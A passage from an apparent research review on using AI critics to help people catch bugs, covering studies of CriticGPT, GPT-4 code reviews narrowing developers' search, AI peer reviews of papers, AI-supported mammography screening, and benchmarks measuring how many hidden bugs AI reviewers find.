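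A small piece of evidence from another field also suggests caution about relying on people to filter out an AI's mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, some of which were deliberately wrong. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Given the chance to revise their own ratings, they did so 21% of the time where the AI was wrong and 17% of the time where it was right. Experts who noticed an error often left their own rating unchanged.

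### Answers already rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also used CriticGPT to audit past approvals. They had it critique a large set of ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called "flawless", most of them not about code. Where the critique identified a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly low rating to 6% of "flawless" answers.

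The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT's reports were at all useful, the answers it flagged were worse than average, and a second rater without a critique would probably have marked down more than 6% of them. The critiques therefore probably made people less than four times as likely to notice a serious problem.

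The paper doesn't report how many answers CriticGPT flagged, and the comparison depends heavily on that number. If CriticGPT flagged 250 of 1,000 "flawless" answers and people confirmed a serious problem in 24% of those, they would have found 60 bad answers, or 6% of the total, which is no more than the second rater would find by rereading everything. If it flagged 500, they would have found 120. In a fair test, some raters would see the flagged answers with the critiques and others would see the same answers without them.

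The audit shows that critiques can help people decide which approvals to recheck. A first rater had passed all the flagged answers, but people confirmed a serious problem in roughly a quarter of them. When the researchers prioritized answers whose critiques scored highly with their reward model, the chance of finding a problem rose and the rate of hallucinated problems fell.

### Choosing the better of two answers

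A list of flaws could help a rater compare answers, but it could also distract the rater if it contains complaints about every answer, including the good one.

Saunders and colleagues began with this task. They treated the majority view of five unaided raters as the right choice and tested whether a critique brought a single rater closer to it. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement. The gain from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from chance, although raters did work faster. The researchers then switched to a flaw-listing task, where effects were easier to measure.

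McAleese and colleagues ran a stricter version, in which the right choice didn't depend on anyone's opinion. They collected pairs of solutions to hard programming-contest problems, each with one that passed all the tests and one that failed. Raters had 20 minutes to pick the correct one, without running the code. Some raters saw a critique of each solution, but this didn't significantly improve their choices.

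The researchers suspected that the critic was too weak for these problems. They had sampled many solutions to get a correct one for each hard problem, but they took only one critique per solution, from an early critic without the search method that later improved CriticGPT. The critic failed to spot the bugs, so its critiques gave the raters little help. Current critics can run code and search for much longer, and might well do better on the same pairs.

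*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports a slightly more positive result for mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. People who judged a small model's answers were right 53% of the time, compared with 56% for people who judged the model's critiques of those answers. The three-point difference is small, though both groups did better than the model itself.

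### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Whether raters find more defects depends largely on what the critique includes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked paid crowd workers whether individual sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and given a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups saw different parts of this output.

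Across all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 88% of the time, and individual workers without help were right 75% of the time. The researchers were most interested in the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right on only about 60% of these, while workers without help were right on 69%. Showing workers the search results and quoted evidence, without the reasoning or verdict, significantly improved their accuracy, to 73%. None of the other eight kinds of help significantly improved it.

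Workers who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict reached about 85% accuracy when it was right, compared with 71% for workers without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than workers without help, even though the instructions had warned them that it could be wrong. Quoted evidence alone raised accuracy to 79% when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", made no measurable difference in either case.

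Unlike CriticGPT's raters, people in this experiment helped to beat the AI on its own main measure. The researchers accepted the fact-checker's verdict wherever it was confident. They gave the other sentences to workers with quoted evidence and took the majority view. This combination was right 91% of the time. In a later round, however, workers from the same pool had improved with practice, from 75% to 83% accuracy without help. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the full output, with verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate.

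A typical comment on code gives a verdict and reasoning, like the help that misled these workers. An input such as `/safedir_evil/x` is closer to quoted evidence. The comparison is loose because nobody in the experiment reviewed code, but it suggests that a comment should include something the reader can check.

### AI reviews of scientific papers

Newer critics have also produced good critiques of work that takes an expert to judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studied 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals whose peer reviews were public. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the manuscripts as first submitted, with access to any supplementary files and code, and could make up to five criticisms each. 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews. The study did not test whether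 reading a critique makes a scientist a better reviewer.

The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, how significant it was, and whether it had enough evidence. The last column below shows the share of criticisms that did well on all three.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
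| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |

About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong, compared with one in 13 for the top-rated human. GPT-5.2 still did better overall because its correct criticisms were more often important. The other two models also did better than the top-rated human, but by margins small enough to be due to chance.

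About 26% of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review of the paper. The scientists judged 82% of these correct and 48% good on all three counts, so an editor who added an AI review would probably learn something new. Further AI reviews would add less, because two AI reviewers made the same criticism far more often than two human reviewers did (21% against 3%).

GPT-5.2's lead over the best human is less certain than it looks in the table. It depends on judgements of significance, and when a second scientist rated the same criticisms, the two scientists agreed on significance only 60% of the time. The limit of five criticisms may also have helped the models, though Kim and colleagues regard it as a stricter standard. A reviewer limited to five can leave out weak criticisms, whereas the human reviews contained nearly nine on average.

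### Waiting for the missed cancers to appear

None of these experiments followed the work after people had judged it, so none could count the defects that everybody missed. A Swedish trial did this kind of follow-up for mammograms. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI.

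In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system estimated the risk of cancer, and the estimate determined whether one or two radiologists read the images. The system also marked suspicious areas, much as a critic comments on particular lines of code. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI-supported procedure reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

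The researchers then waited two years and counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. That is 12% fewer, but the difference could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure.

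By counting the missed cancers, the researchers could calculate sensitivity, the medical term for recall. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Adding the interval cancers brings the totals to about 7.95 and 6.76. The trial reported that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did not increase false alarms among women without cancer.

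The CriticGPT experiment measured recall only on known bugs, whereas the Swedish follow-up could include cancers that no radiologist or AI system had noticed, because they later caused symptoms or showed up in another examination. The follow-up also measured harm. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), though the researchers present this difference as descriptive and did not test it.

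In the follow-up, screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have gone undiagnosed for at least two years without AI. Finding them early may still have helped, since most were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The expert panel considers a real benefit more likely than overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Similarly, to learn how much the extra bugs found by a critic matter, researchers would have to follow code approved with and without critiques and count the failures in each group, rather than count comments.

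## Does an AI review narrow what professional developers check?

CriticGPT's raters mostly kept or deleted its comments and seldom added their own. A developer who approves code this way will miss whatever the critic missed. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested whether professional developers search less widely when they start from an AI review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites their controlled study as a reason not to trust such reviews too much.

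### Three ways to start a review

The 29 participants averaged 11 years of programming experience, and all but one worked as professional developers. They reviewed small programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a maze generator, a stopwatch and a to-do list. There were six programs, each in a Java and a Python version, and the researchers had planted 48 issues across the 12 versions. About three in ten were functional bugs, and the rest were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code, overlong methods or documentation that didn't match the code. The researchers left out bugs that would crash the program, since an author would normally notice those before asking for a review.

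The experiment had three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. In the first, developers had no AI review. In the second, the editor already contained comments from GPT-4, which the researchers had simply asked for a detailed code review. The third simulated a critic that catches every planted issue. The researchers wrote a comment on each issue, had ChatGPT reword the comments, and told participants the review was AI-generated. In both assisted conditions, developers could keep, edit or delete the supplied comments and add their own.

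| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (average) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept (average) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
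| Time per review (average) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |

Developers kept an average of 89% of the supplied comments, according to the paper, although the average counts in its table give about 81% for GPT-4's reviews.

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Yet developers who started from these reviews found a median of 50%, the same as developers who started without one. Their final reviews were longer, but mainly because of less important issues. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and the planted issues averaged 2.2, compared with 1.8 for the other issues that unaided developers reported and 1.6 for GPT-4's other issues. For example, GPT-4 commented that some fairly clear code might benefit from an explanation, but it missed a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

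The AI reviews didn't save time either. Developers took longer on average in both assisted conditions, though times varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. Even when every supplied comment was correct, developers had to read it and check it against the code. Their confidence in the finished review was about the same in all three conditions.

### What the AI review displaced

Developers with GPT-4's review each commented on about as many lines as anyone else, but they tended to comment on the same ones, so together they covered 23% fewer distinct lines than unaided developers. On the Java program that converts numbers, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places that neither of the others mentioned, while three reviewers with GPT-4's comments raised three. A team assigns two people to a change in the hope that the second will notice something the first missed,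 which is less likely when both have read the same AI review.

Tufano and colleagues think that the AI review biased developers towards the places it mentioned, replacing part of their own search. The counts fit this explanation. Excluding the AI-supplied issues they kept, developers with GPT-4 averaged about 4.7 issues of their own per review, compared with 7.7 for unaided developers. Some of that drop is inevitable, because developers don't need to write a comment that is already there.

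The evidence for displacement is still indirect. The researchers recorded comments and actions in the editor, not eye movements, so a developer may have read the rest of the program carefully and found nothing to add. GPT-4's reviews also drew attention to lines that developers in the other two conditions didn't comment on (181 of the 371). Developers with the complete review still added 5.6 issues of their own on average, even though the review already covered everything the researchers had planted.

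The medians could also be identical because GPT-4 found only issues that developers would have found anyway. In that case, its review would add nothing even for someone who searched as hard as before. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare how often developers found the planted issues that GPT-4 missed, with and without its review. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

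### Ten defects and two readers

Suppose a code change contains ten defects. The critic finds four of them, and a developer working alone would find five. Assume the developer accepts the critic's four correct comments. Together they then find more defects than the developer would alone only if the developer finds at least two that the critic missed.

How easy that is depends on how many defects both would have found:

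| Defects that both would find | Others the developer would find alone | Total if the developer searches as usual | What the developer must add to beat five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 2 of the 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 of the 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | both |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | impossible |

Suppose a program has ten defects, and a developer working alone would find five of them while an AI critic finds four. If they find defects independently, two will overlap on average, so the developer will add three to the critic's four, for a total of seven. But if reading the critique makes the developer search less and add only one, the total is five, the same as without the critic. If the developer stops searching altogether, the total is four, one fewer than without the critic.

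The same calculation with GPT-4's 42% and the developers' 50% gives about 71% for two independent readers who both search fully. The developers reached 50%, so there was heavy overlap, substantial displacement, or some of each.

Now suppose the critic finds seven of the ten defects. A developer who finds no others still ends up with seven, two more than they would have found alone. Because of displacement, they may miss one or two of the remaining three that they might otherwise have found, but the review is no longer worse than one without a critic.

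The difference between these results and those with raters is probably due in large part to how good each critic was compared with the people using it. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than the raters did alone, so the raters could do better just by keeping its comments. GPT-4, with a one-sentence prompt, found fewer of the planted issues than the developers did. In both experiments people added little to the critic's comments, but this mattered more when the critic was weaker than the person reading them.

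### How far the result applies today

The experiment was small, as Tufano and colleagues acknowledge. After adjusting for the program and the developer's experience, they estimate that GPT-4's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the margin of error runs from roughly halving the odds to doubling them. If half of unaided developers find an issue, anywhere from about a third to two thirds could find it with GPT-4's review.

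The critic is also out of date, because GPT-4 saw only the program in its prompt, while current AI reviewers can search the repository and run code. On programs this short, a current reviewer would probably find more than 42% of the planted issues, which would bring the result closer to the one with raters. But real changes are often much larger than these programs. In Murphy-Hill's survey, 47% of respondents said the changes they reviewed were too large at least half the time. A developer with half an hour to review a huge change has more reason to go straight to the flagged lines.

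An older experiment suggests that comments can also widen a reviewer's search. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, gave 85 developers a code change with three planted bugs, two of one kind and one of another. About half of the developers saw a comment from an earlier human reviewer that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. In one version, the matching bugs were missing checks for an empty value passed into a function, a kind of bug reviewers rarely look for. Of the 21 developers who saw the comment in that version, 13 found the second missing check, compared with two of the 17 who didn't see the comment.

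The researchers had expected the comment to distract people from the other kind of bug. Fourteen of the 21 developers who saw the comment found that bug, compared with 14 of the 17 who didn't. The difference points towards distraction but could easily be chance in groups this small. The comment had no clear effect in the other version, where it was about a kind of bug that reviewers normally look for. Spadini and colleagues concluded that comments act as reminders.

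Similarly, a comment on one `/safedir` check might prompt an approver to look for other copies of that check. The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. A single comment from a colleague encourages the reader to keep checking, while a list of nine may look like a complete review. No experiment has directly compared a single comment with a list.

No controlled or eye-tracking study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Tufano and colleagues' comparison using a current model. Several recent experiments are similar but vary a different factor. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), researchers tracked developers' eyes while they reviewed four pull requests, parts of which were labeled as AI-written, although people had written all the code. The labels led developers to spend more time but not to look more thoroughly.

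*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compares eight related studies. In one, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to decide whether to accept proposed code revisions. Labelling a revision as human or AI work had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. In another, Alami and colleagues used focus groups to compare accountability in peer review and AI-assisted review, but they didn't count defects.

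More recent evidence on attention is mainly self-reported by developers. Among those in Murphy-Hill's survey who had responded to AI-generated comments, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant, and 57% said they used them to understand the change or guide their attention. As with CriticGPT's raters, checking the comments removes false alarms but doesn't find defects the critic missed.

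Some narrowing is deliberate. In the same survey, 71% said that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and some interviewees who trusted AI to clear up smaller defects felt comfortable reviewing at that level. This division of labour is sensible if the critic catches the smaller defects. But 54% of respondents said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time.

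### Who should read first

Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers review the code themselves before they see the AI's comments. In the example above, the developer would first find five defects, and the critic would then add any of its four that the developer had missed. The total would be at least five if the developer searched as hard as usual, but a developer who knows that a critic will check the code next may skim it. This order also can't save time, since the developer does a full review and then reads the critic's.

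On many teams, the AI reviews a change before the human does. Among Murphy-Hill's respondents, 93% had seen an AI reviewer comment on changes they reviewed. A team could hide those comments until the human reviewer has submitted their own, but nobody seems to have tested whether this helps.

Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, tried a different remedy at the Swedish company WirelessCar. They built an assistant on OpenAI's o4-mini that could look up the change, the source code and the ticket that requested the work. Ten employees, most of them software engineers, each reviewed two real pull requests, one with an assistant that began with a summary and a list of possible problems, and one with an assistant that only answered questions. The researchers designed the second version partly in response to Tufano and colleagues'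 finding, so that developers would examine the whole change without relying on the AI's first hints.

Participants generally preferred to have the review upfront, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code, but some preferred to ask questions when they knew the code well or wanted full control. One developer felt "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and worried about missing something else while focusing on them. Another guessed that a team that now misses ten issues might miss only two with such a tool. The researchers relied on interviews and observation and didn't measure how many defects each version helped people find, so their results don't show which developer was right.

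The developers' preferences are still a reason for concern, because they most wanted the AI to go first on unfamiliar code, where they would be least able to notice what it had left out. One participant suggested a compromise in which the assistant explains what the code does, and the developer then looks for problems before asking the assistant whether there are any more. This would give the developer the context they lack without giving them a list of places to look.

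A tool could also interrupt the approval, for example by requiring the developer to name a part of the change that the critic didn't comment on and say what they checked there. Designers call such a step a cognitive forcing function, because it requires deliberate judgement when people tend to rely on a quick impression. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants, in which such steps reduced overreliance on AI but didn't eliminate it, and explanations didn't reduce it.

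That experiment wasn't about software review. According to the same work, experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text to get past the prompt. If their deadlines stay the same, they may also have less time for the changes that need the most thought.

Respondents to Murphy-Hill's survey favoured another arrangement, in which authors check their own work, often with an AI reviewer, before a colleague sees it. If the author fixes everything the AI reviewer found, the colleague has no flagged lines to focus on. But the colleague knows an AI has already inspected the change and may take the absence of comments as a good sign.

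### When the critic finds nothing

One of the GPT-4 reviews in Tufano and colleagues' experiment reported no issues in the Python stopwatch program, which contained four planted issues. The paper doesn't report separate results for the developers who received this review.

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an AI reviewer used in industry, quotes a survey respondent who said reviewers might overlook a problem, assuming "the bot would have written it". In Murphy-Hill's survey, 46% of respondents said that, at least half the time, they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Respondents reported helpful strategies for most problems with AI review, but none for overreliance.

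A change is less likely to have a defect if the critic flags none, and how much less likely depends on the critic's recall. Suppose 100 changes have one defect each, and developers without a critic would find half of the defects. A critic with 42% recall flags 42 defects and misses 58. If developers fix every defect the critic flags and still find half of the others, 29 get through. If they approve the unflagged changes without reading them, all 58 get through, compared with 50 without the critic.

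With 75% recall, only 25 defects would get through even if nobody read the changes the critic didn't flag. A team could reasonably see that as an improvement, but the figure assumes that the critic catches 75% of every kind of defect that matters, including those that depend on the business or the customer's intentions. Developers would also miss the defects the critic missed, half of which they would have found by reading those changes.

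A related experiment suggests that people do relax when nothing looks wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tracked the gaze of 36 people as they completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that visibly failed the checks, or had a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they made only generic checks, didn't run a test that would expose the problem, or misread the evidence. They had no AI critique to read, but a clean AI review gives an approver a similar signal that all is well.

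Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners and recommend that review tools show unresolved uncertainty. A clean review could, for example, list the files the critic read, the tests it ran and the questions it couldn't answer. An approver would then know where to start looking, but might not read the list after many clean reviews in the same week.

Trębacz and colleagues warn about overreliance, which had already begun to appear at OpenAI. They consider the problem "not that prominent now", based on how often reported issues remain unresolved. That measure misses any bug in a change the reviewer didn't comment on.

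## What share of hidden bugs do AI critics catch?

Published figures run from 8% to over 90%, depending on the critic, the bugs and how researchers know the bugs are there. To measure recall, researchers need a list of defects that doesn't come from the critic. They can plant bugs in working code, run generated code against hidden tests that neither the generator nor the critic has seen, or search a real project's history for bugs that people found and fixed. Each approach has its own bias. Planted bugs may differ from natural ones, hidden tests are only as good as the specification behind them, and a project's history omits bugs that nobody noticed.

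### Planted bugs

In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewed 42 digital circuit designs, some with natural bugs, which a model had made while writing the design, and some with planted bugs, such as a swapped operator. Across all reviews, the models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. This is plausibly because a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, while a natural one is in code that a model generated to look right.

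The gap was much wider in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), which compared planted and natural bugs in short Python functions. A critic flagged 90 of 92 functions with planted bugs and 33 of 110 with natural ones. The two sets came from different programming tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

Planted bugs can be hard to find, and those in the CriticGPT experiment were harder to find than the natural ones. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) also selected for difficulty. It contains five sets of problems with correct and flawed solutions, including one set on programming. For that set, GPT-4 inserted a subtle bug into correct solutions to contest problems, and tests confirmed that the bug was real. The researchers then kept 325 flawed solutions that GPT-4 failed to recognise as flawed. The resulting set is useful for comparing critics,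 but it can't show what share of ordinary bugs they catch, because the easy ones were left out.

The datasets test separately whether a model can tell that a solution is flawed and whether it can identify the error. In the programming set, GPT-4 also wrote explanations supporting the correct verdict, sometimes after being told which side to argue. Human programmers found problems in 323 of these 648 explanations. So a critic can reach the right verdict and still mislead the approver about where the error is.

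Experts don't always agree on what counts as an error. For the surgery questions, two reviewers checked 2,383 sentences of model-written argument, and about a fifth of the sentences drew an objection from only one of them. On some tasks, experts did better than the best models Recchia and colleagues tested, but those models date from early 2025 or before.

### Eight readings of the same code

Hidden tests can measure how many bugs critics catch without using artificially planted bugs or relying on experts who may disagree. In Dong's main study, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 short programming tasks and could see some of the tests. Dong discarded the solutions that failed these visible tests and ran the rest against a larger hidden set, where 110 failed at least one test and 910 passed them all.

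The critic, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, read all 110 defective solutions and 150 randomly chosen correct ones. Dong gave it the task description, the visible tests and the code. He had it read each solution eight times, afresh each time, and counted a solution as flagged if the critic reported at least one problem serious enough to block it.

On average, the critic flagged 10.7% of the defective solutions in a single reading. Over eight readings, it flagged 30.0% of them at least once, with a margin of error from 20% to 41%. It also flagged 16.0% of the correct solutions at least once. Dong registered this analysis before running the study.

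If all the bugs were equally hard to catch, eight readings would have found about twice as many as they did. Suppose each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching any given bug. One reading would miss the bug with probability 0.893, and all eight would miss it with probability 0.893⁸, or about 40%. Eight readings would therefore catch about 60% of the bugs.

The published figures also show how unevenly the critic's flags fell:

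| Number of readings that flagged the bug | Bugs expected if all were equally hard | Bugs observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 77 |
| One | 43 | 17 |
| Two or more | 23 | 16 |

The 16 bugs in the bottom row received about four fifths of all the flags. On average, the critic caught each of them in nearly five of the eight readings. It therefore found a few bugs fairly reliably and most of the others rarely or never, so hardly any bug had a catch rate close to the 10.7% average.

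The 77 bugs that escaped may still be detectable. A bug with a 2% chance of being caught per reading would escape eight readings about 85% of the time. The eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points to recall, so Dong reports diminishing returns rather than a ceiling. Adding readings by two other models, for a total of 20 readings, raised recall to 48.2% but also raised the share of correct solutions flagged to 36.0%.

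These figures count any serious complaint about a defective solution as a catch, even if the complaint isn't about the actual defect. Dong kept the text of one reading, in which the critic reported problems in nine of the 110 defective solutions. Two models judged that the critic had described the real failure in five to seven of those nine, though the models often disagreed.

The study used short, self-contained functions, and every bug had already passed the visible tests. The critic therefore caught 30% of the bugs that the tests missed. That is the more relevant figure for hidden defects, but it doesn't directly carry over to large changes.

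### One more sentence of instruction

Dong also added one sentence to the critic's instructions, telling it to "find what the visible tests do not cover". Over eight readings, recall rose from 30.0% to 60.9%, but the share of correct solutions flagged rose by a larger factor, from 16.0% to 36.7%.

On a smaller set, where the critic read each solution once, the added sentence raised the number of defective solutions flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. This comparison was exploratory, as Dong hadn't registered it in advance. After the generator revised its code once in response to the critic, solutions passed the hidden tests 5.4 percentage points more often with the added sentence than without it. Unlike the increase in flagging, this difference could easily be chance.

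### Behaviour that nobody specified

Hidden tests can fail code for reasons that no critic could infer from the task. Suppose a task asks for the most common word in a text but doesn't mention ties. The generated function returns whichever tied word appears first in the text, but the hidden tests require the one that comes first alphabetically. The function counts as defective, even though a critic reading the task description has no reason to call it wrong.

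Many of the missed bugs seem to involve unclear task descriptions. Of the 110 defective solutions, 57 escaped all 20 readings by the three models. Two models judged that in 44 of those 57, the description didn't settle what the code should do on the inputs where it failed. This analysis was post hoc, and one of the two raters was the AI agent that ran the study. An earlier classification had attributed most of the same failures to inputs that the visible tests didn't exercise. Separate researchers had identified 11 of the tasks as badly specified, and the two models agreed on nine of them, which gives the later judgement some outside support.

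Critics can catch bugs that come from an open specification, but less often than other bugs. Over 40 readings, a wider set of critics flagged at least once 43 of the 68 bugs that both raters attributed to the specification (63%), compared with 35 of the other 42 (83%). A critic may notice an ambiguous case and guess what the tests expect, or it may flag the code for an unrelated reason.

Dong then tried filling in the missing rules. He gave a model the inputs on which a solution failed, but not the expected answers, and had it guess one rule to add to the description. The critic correctly diagnosed nine of 32 bugs with the added rules, compared with none with the original descriptions. The added rule agreed with the hidden tests in all nine cases and contradicted them in most of the others. The nine bugs came from only five tasks, too few to rule out chance once related solutions are counted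 together.

Recall measured with hidden tests therefore depends partly on how well the tasks were written. In a real review, the critic could point out that the description doesn't cover ties, and the approver could decide how to handle them. With hidden tests, that comment wouldn't count toward recall unless the critic also flagged the code.

### Faults that code can check

Deterministic checks, which are ordinary programs that apply fixed rules, can find some faults without a model. Dong compared the critic with these checks in two preregistered studies of planted faults, one in reported scientific results and one in data.

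For the study of results, Dong took 74 correct scientific programs and built a small package around each, with the program's output log, a results file and a written report. Each package had a clean copy and a copy with a wrong number. The wrong number made the files disagree in 49 of the faulty copies and appeared in all three files in the other 25.

The deterministic check traced every number in the report to its source. It flagged all 49 inconsistent packages and none of the 25 consistent ones, because it compared the files only with each other, not with what the program should produce. The critic flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. Dong later read the critic's comments and judged that 21 of the 23 described the fault soundly and the other two relied on wrong calculations.

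A simpler check, rerunning the program and comparing its output with the report, caught 70 of the 74 faults, including nearly all the consistent ones. The four it missed were differences small enough to fall within the comparison's tolerance. A critic's ability to calculate by hand is therefore most useful where nobody can run the code.

The data study used 280 small tables from physical science, each with a description of its columns and units. Half of the tables were clean. A deterministic validator checked for rule violations such as out-of-range values and duplicate rows.

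| Reviewer | Faulty tables flagged (of 140) | Clean tables flagged (of 140) |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic validator | 92 | 0 |
| Critic, four readings | 65 | 4 |
| Either | 112 | 4 |

The critic did best on faults that required understanding the columns. For example, it noticed that three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres couldn't have an average radius of 1.6 picometres. The unit in that cell was wrong, and no simple range check had caught it. But the critic missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, which the validator caught easily, and all 20 in which the values to be predicted had been shuffled between rows. A post hoc analysis that counted only comments about the planted fault lowered the critic's total from 65 to 61 and the combined total from 112 to 110.

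The critic also flagged 12 of the 74 supposedly clean packages in the results study. Dong read those comments and found that eight were correct, because the packages contained mistakes Dong had introduced by accident. A measured false-positive rate can therefore be too high if nobody checks the supposedly clean work for mistakes.

### Bugs from real pull requests

To test critics on realistic changes, researchers take a bug that people have fixed and search the project's history for the pull request that introduced it. The critic then reviews that pull request in its original form.

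*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI critics on 174 bugs from 11 open-source Python projects. A model had already removed bugs it classified as not preventable by careful review, but the best critics still caught only about a third of the rest. Most of the critics saw only the changed lines and couldn't run code. Google's Gemini Code Assist, the only commercial reviewer in the study, caught 8.1% of the known bugs, although judges considered 78.0% of its comments useful.

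More recent models do much better. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* reports a test on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, in which critics could search the repository and run code. Claude Opus 5 named the known bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time on the same benchmark.

That average combines bugs that human reviewers caught before the merge, of which Opus 5 caught 79.6%, with bugs that people found only afterwards, of which it caught 64.2%. The second figure is probably the best current estimate for hidden bugs in open-source code, since those bugs had got past the original approver, but it leaves out bugs that nobody has found. Critics' recall was up to 25.5% lower on 800 pull requests from a large company's private code. Finding bugs there more often required knowledge of the rest of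 the project, and the models couldn't have seen the code in training.

Other benchmarks use human review comments as the answer key, and critics score lower on them. In *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), eight models detected between 15% and 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised in 350 pull requests. All eight did worse when the prompt included more of the surrounding code. OpenAI's reviewer did better with more context, but it could search the repository and run code, while Kumar's models had to work with a short, fixed selection.

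*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turned 234 human review comments into tests. A coding agent revised each pull request using the critic's comments, and the critic earned credit if the revised code passed. Four review tools scored between 20.1% and 32.1%, and together they covered 41.5%. But most of the tests checked the code's text rather than running it, so a critic could lose credit for suggesting a different fix. The researchers also read 92 of the tools' comments and judged 84% useful.

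A low score on such a benchmark may therefore mean only that the critic and the human reviewers noticed different things. The human comments are also far from complete. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started with 391 issues that reviewers had raised in 200 pull requests. Six models then reviewed the same changes, and 80 software engineers checked the results. This added 1,114 valid issues, so the original reviewers had raised only about a quarter of the issues now known. The longer list is also biased, because it still lacks anything that both people and these models missed. The study then tested five of the six models against this list, which probably raised their scores.

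*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) shows that an incomplete list of known bugs can badly misrepresent a critic. The researchers took 20 software projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs in them that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Models then searched each entire project for bugs, which is harder than reviewing one pull request. The best run found 20.8% of the listed bugs. In every run, at most 8.1% of the reported bugs matched one on the list.

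A panel of models judged about 85% of a sample of the reports valid, although more than nine in ten of all the reports would count as wrong if the list were treated as complete. The panel agreed with a human grader on 93% of the cases that both could decide. The models tended to report local errors such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some kind of input. The researchers estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs the models reported would remain unfixed for at least ten years. Many of these bugs may never matter to anyone, so each additional bug found may not be a gain.

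### Recall without false positives

A critic can reach 100% recall by flagging everything. Dong's results show how much recall can change when the model stays the same. All the figures below come from GPT-5.6 Terra, and the one-reading rate for correct code is calculated from other published figures.

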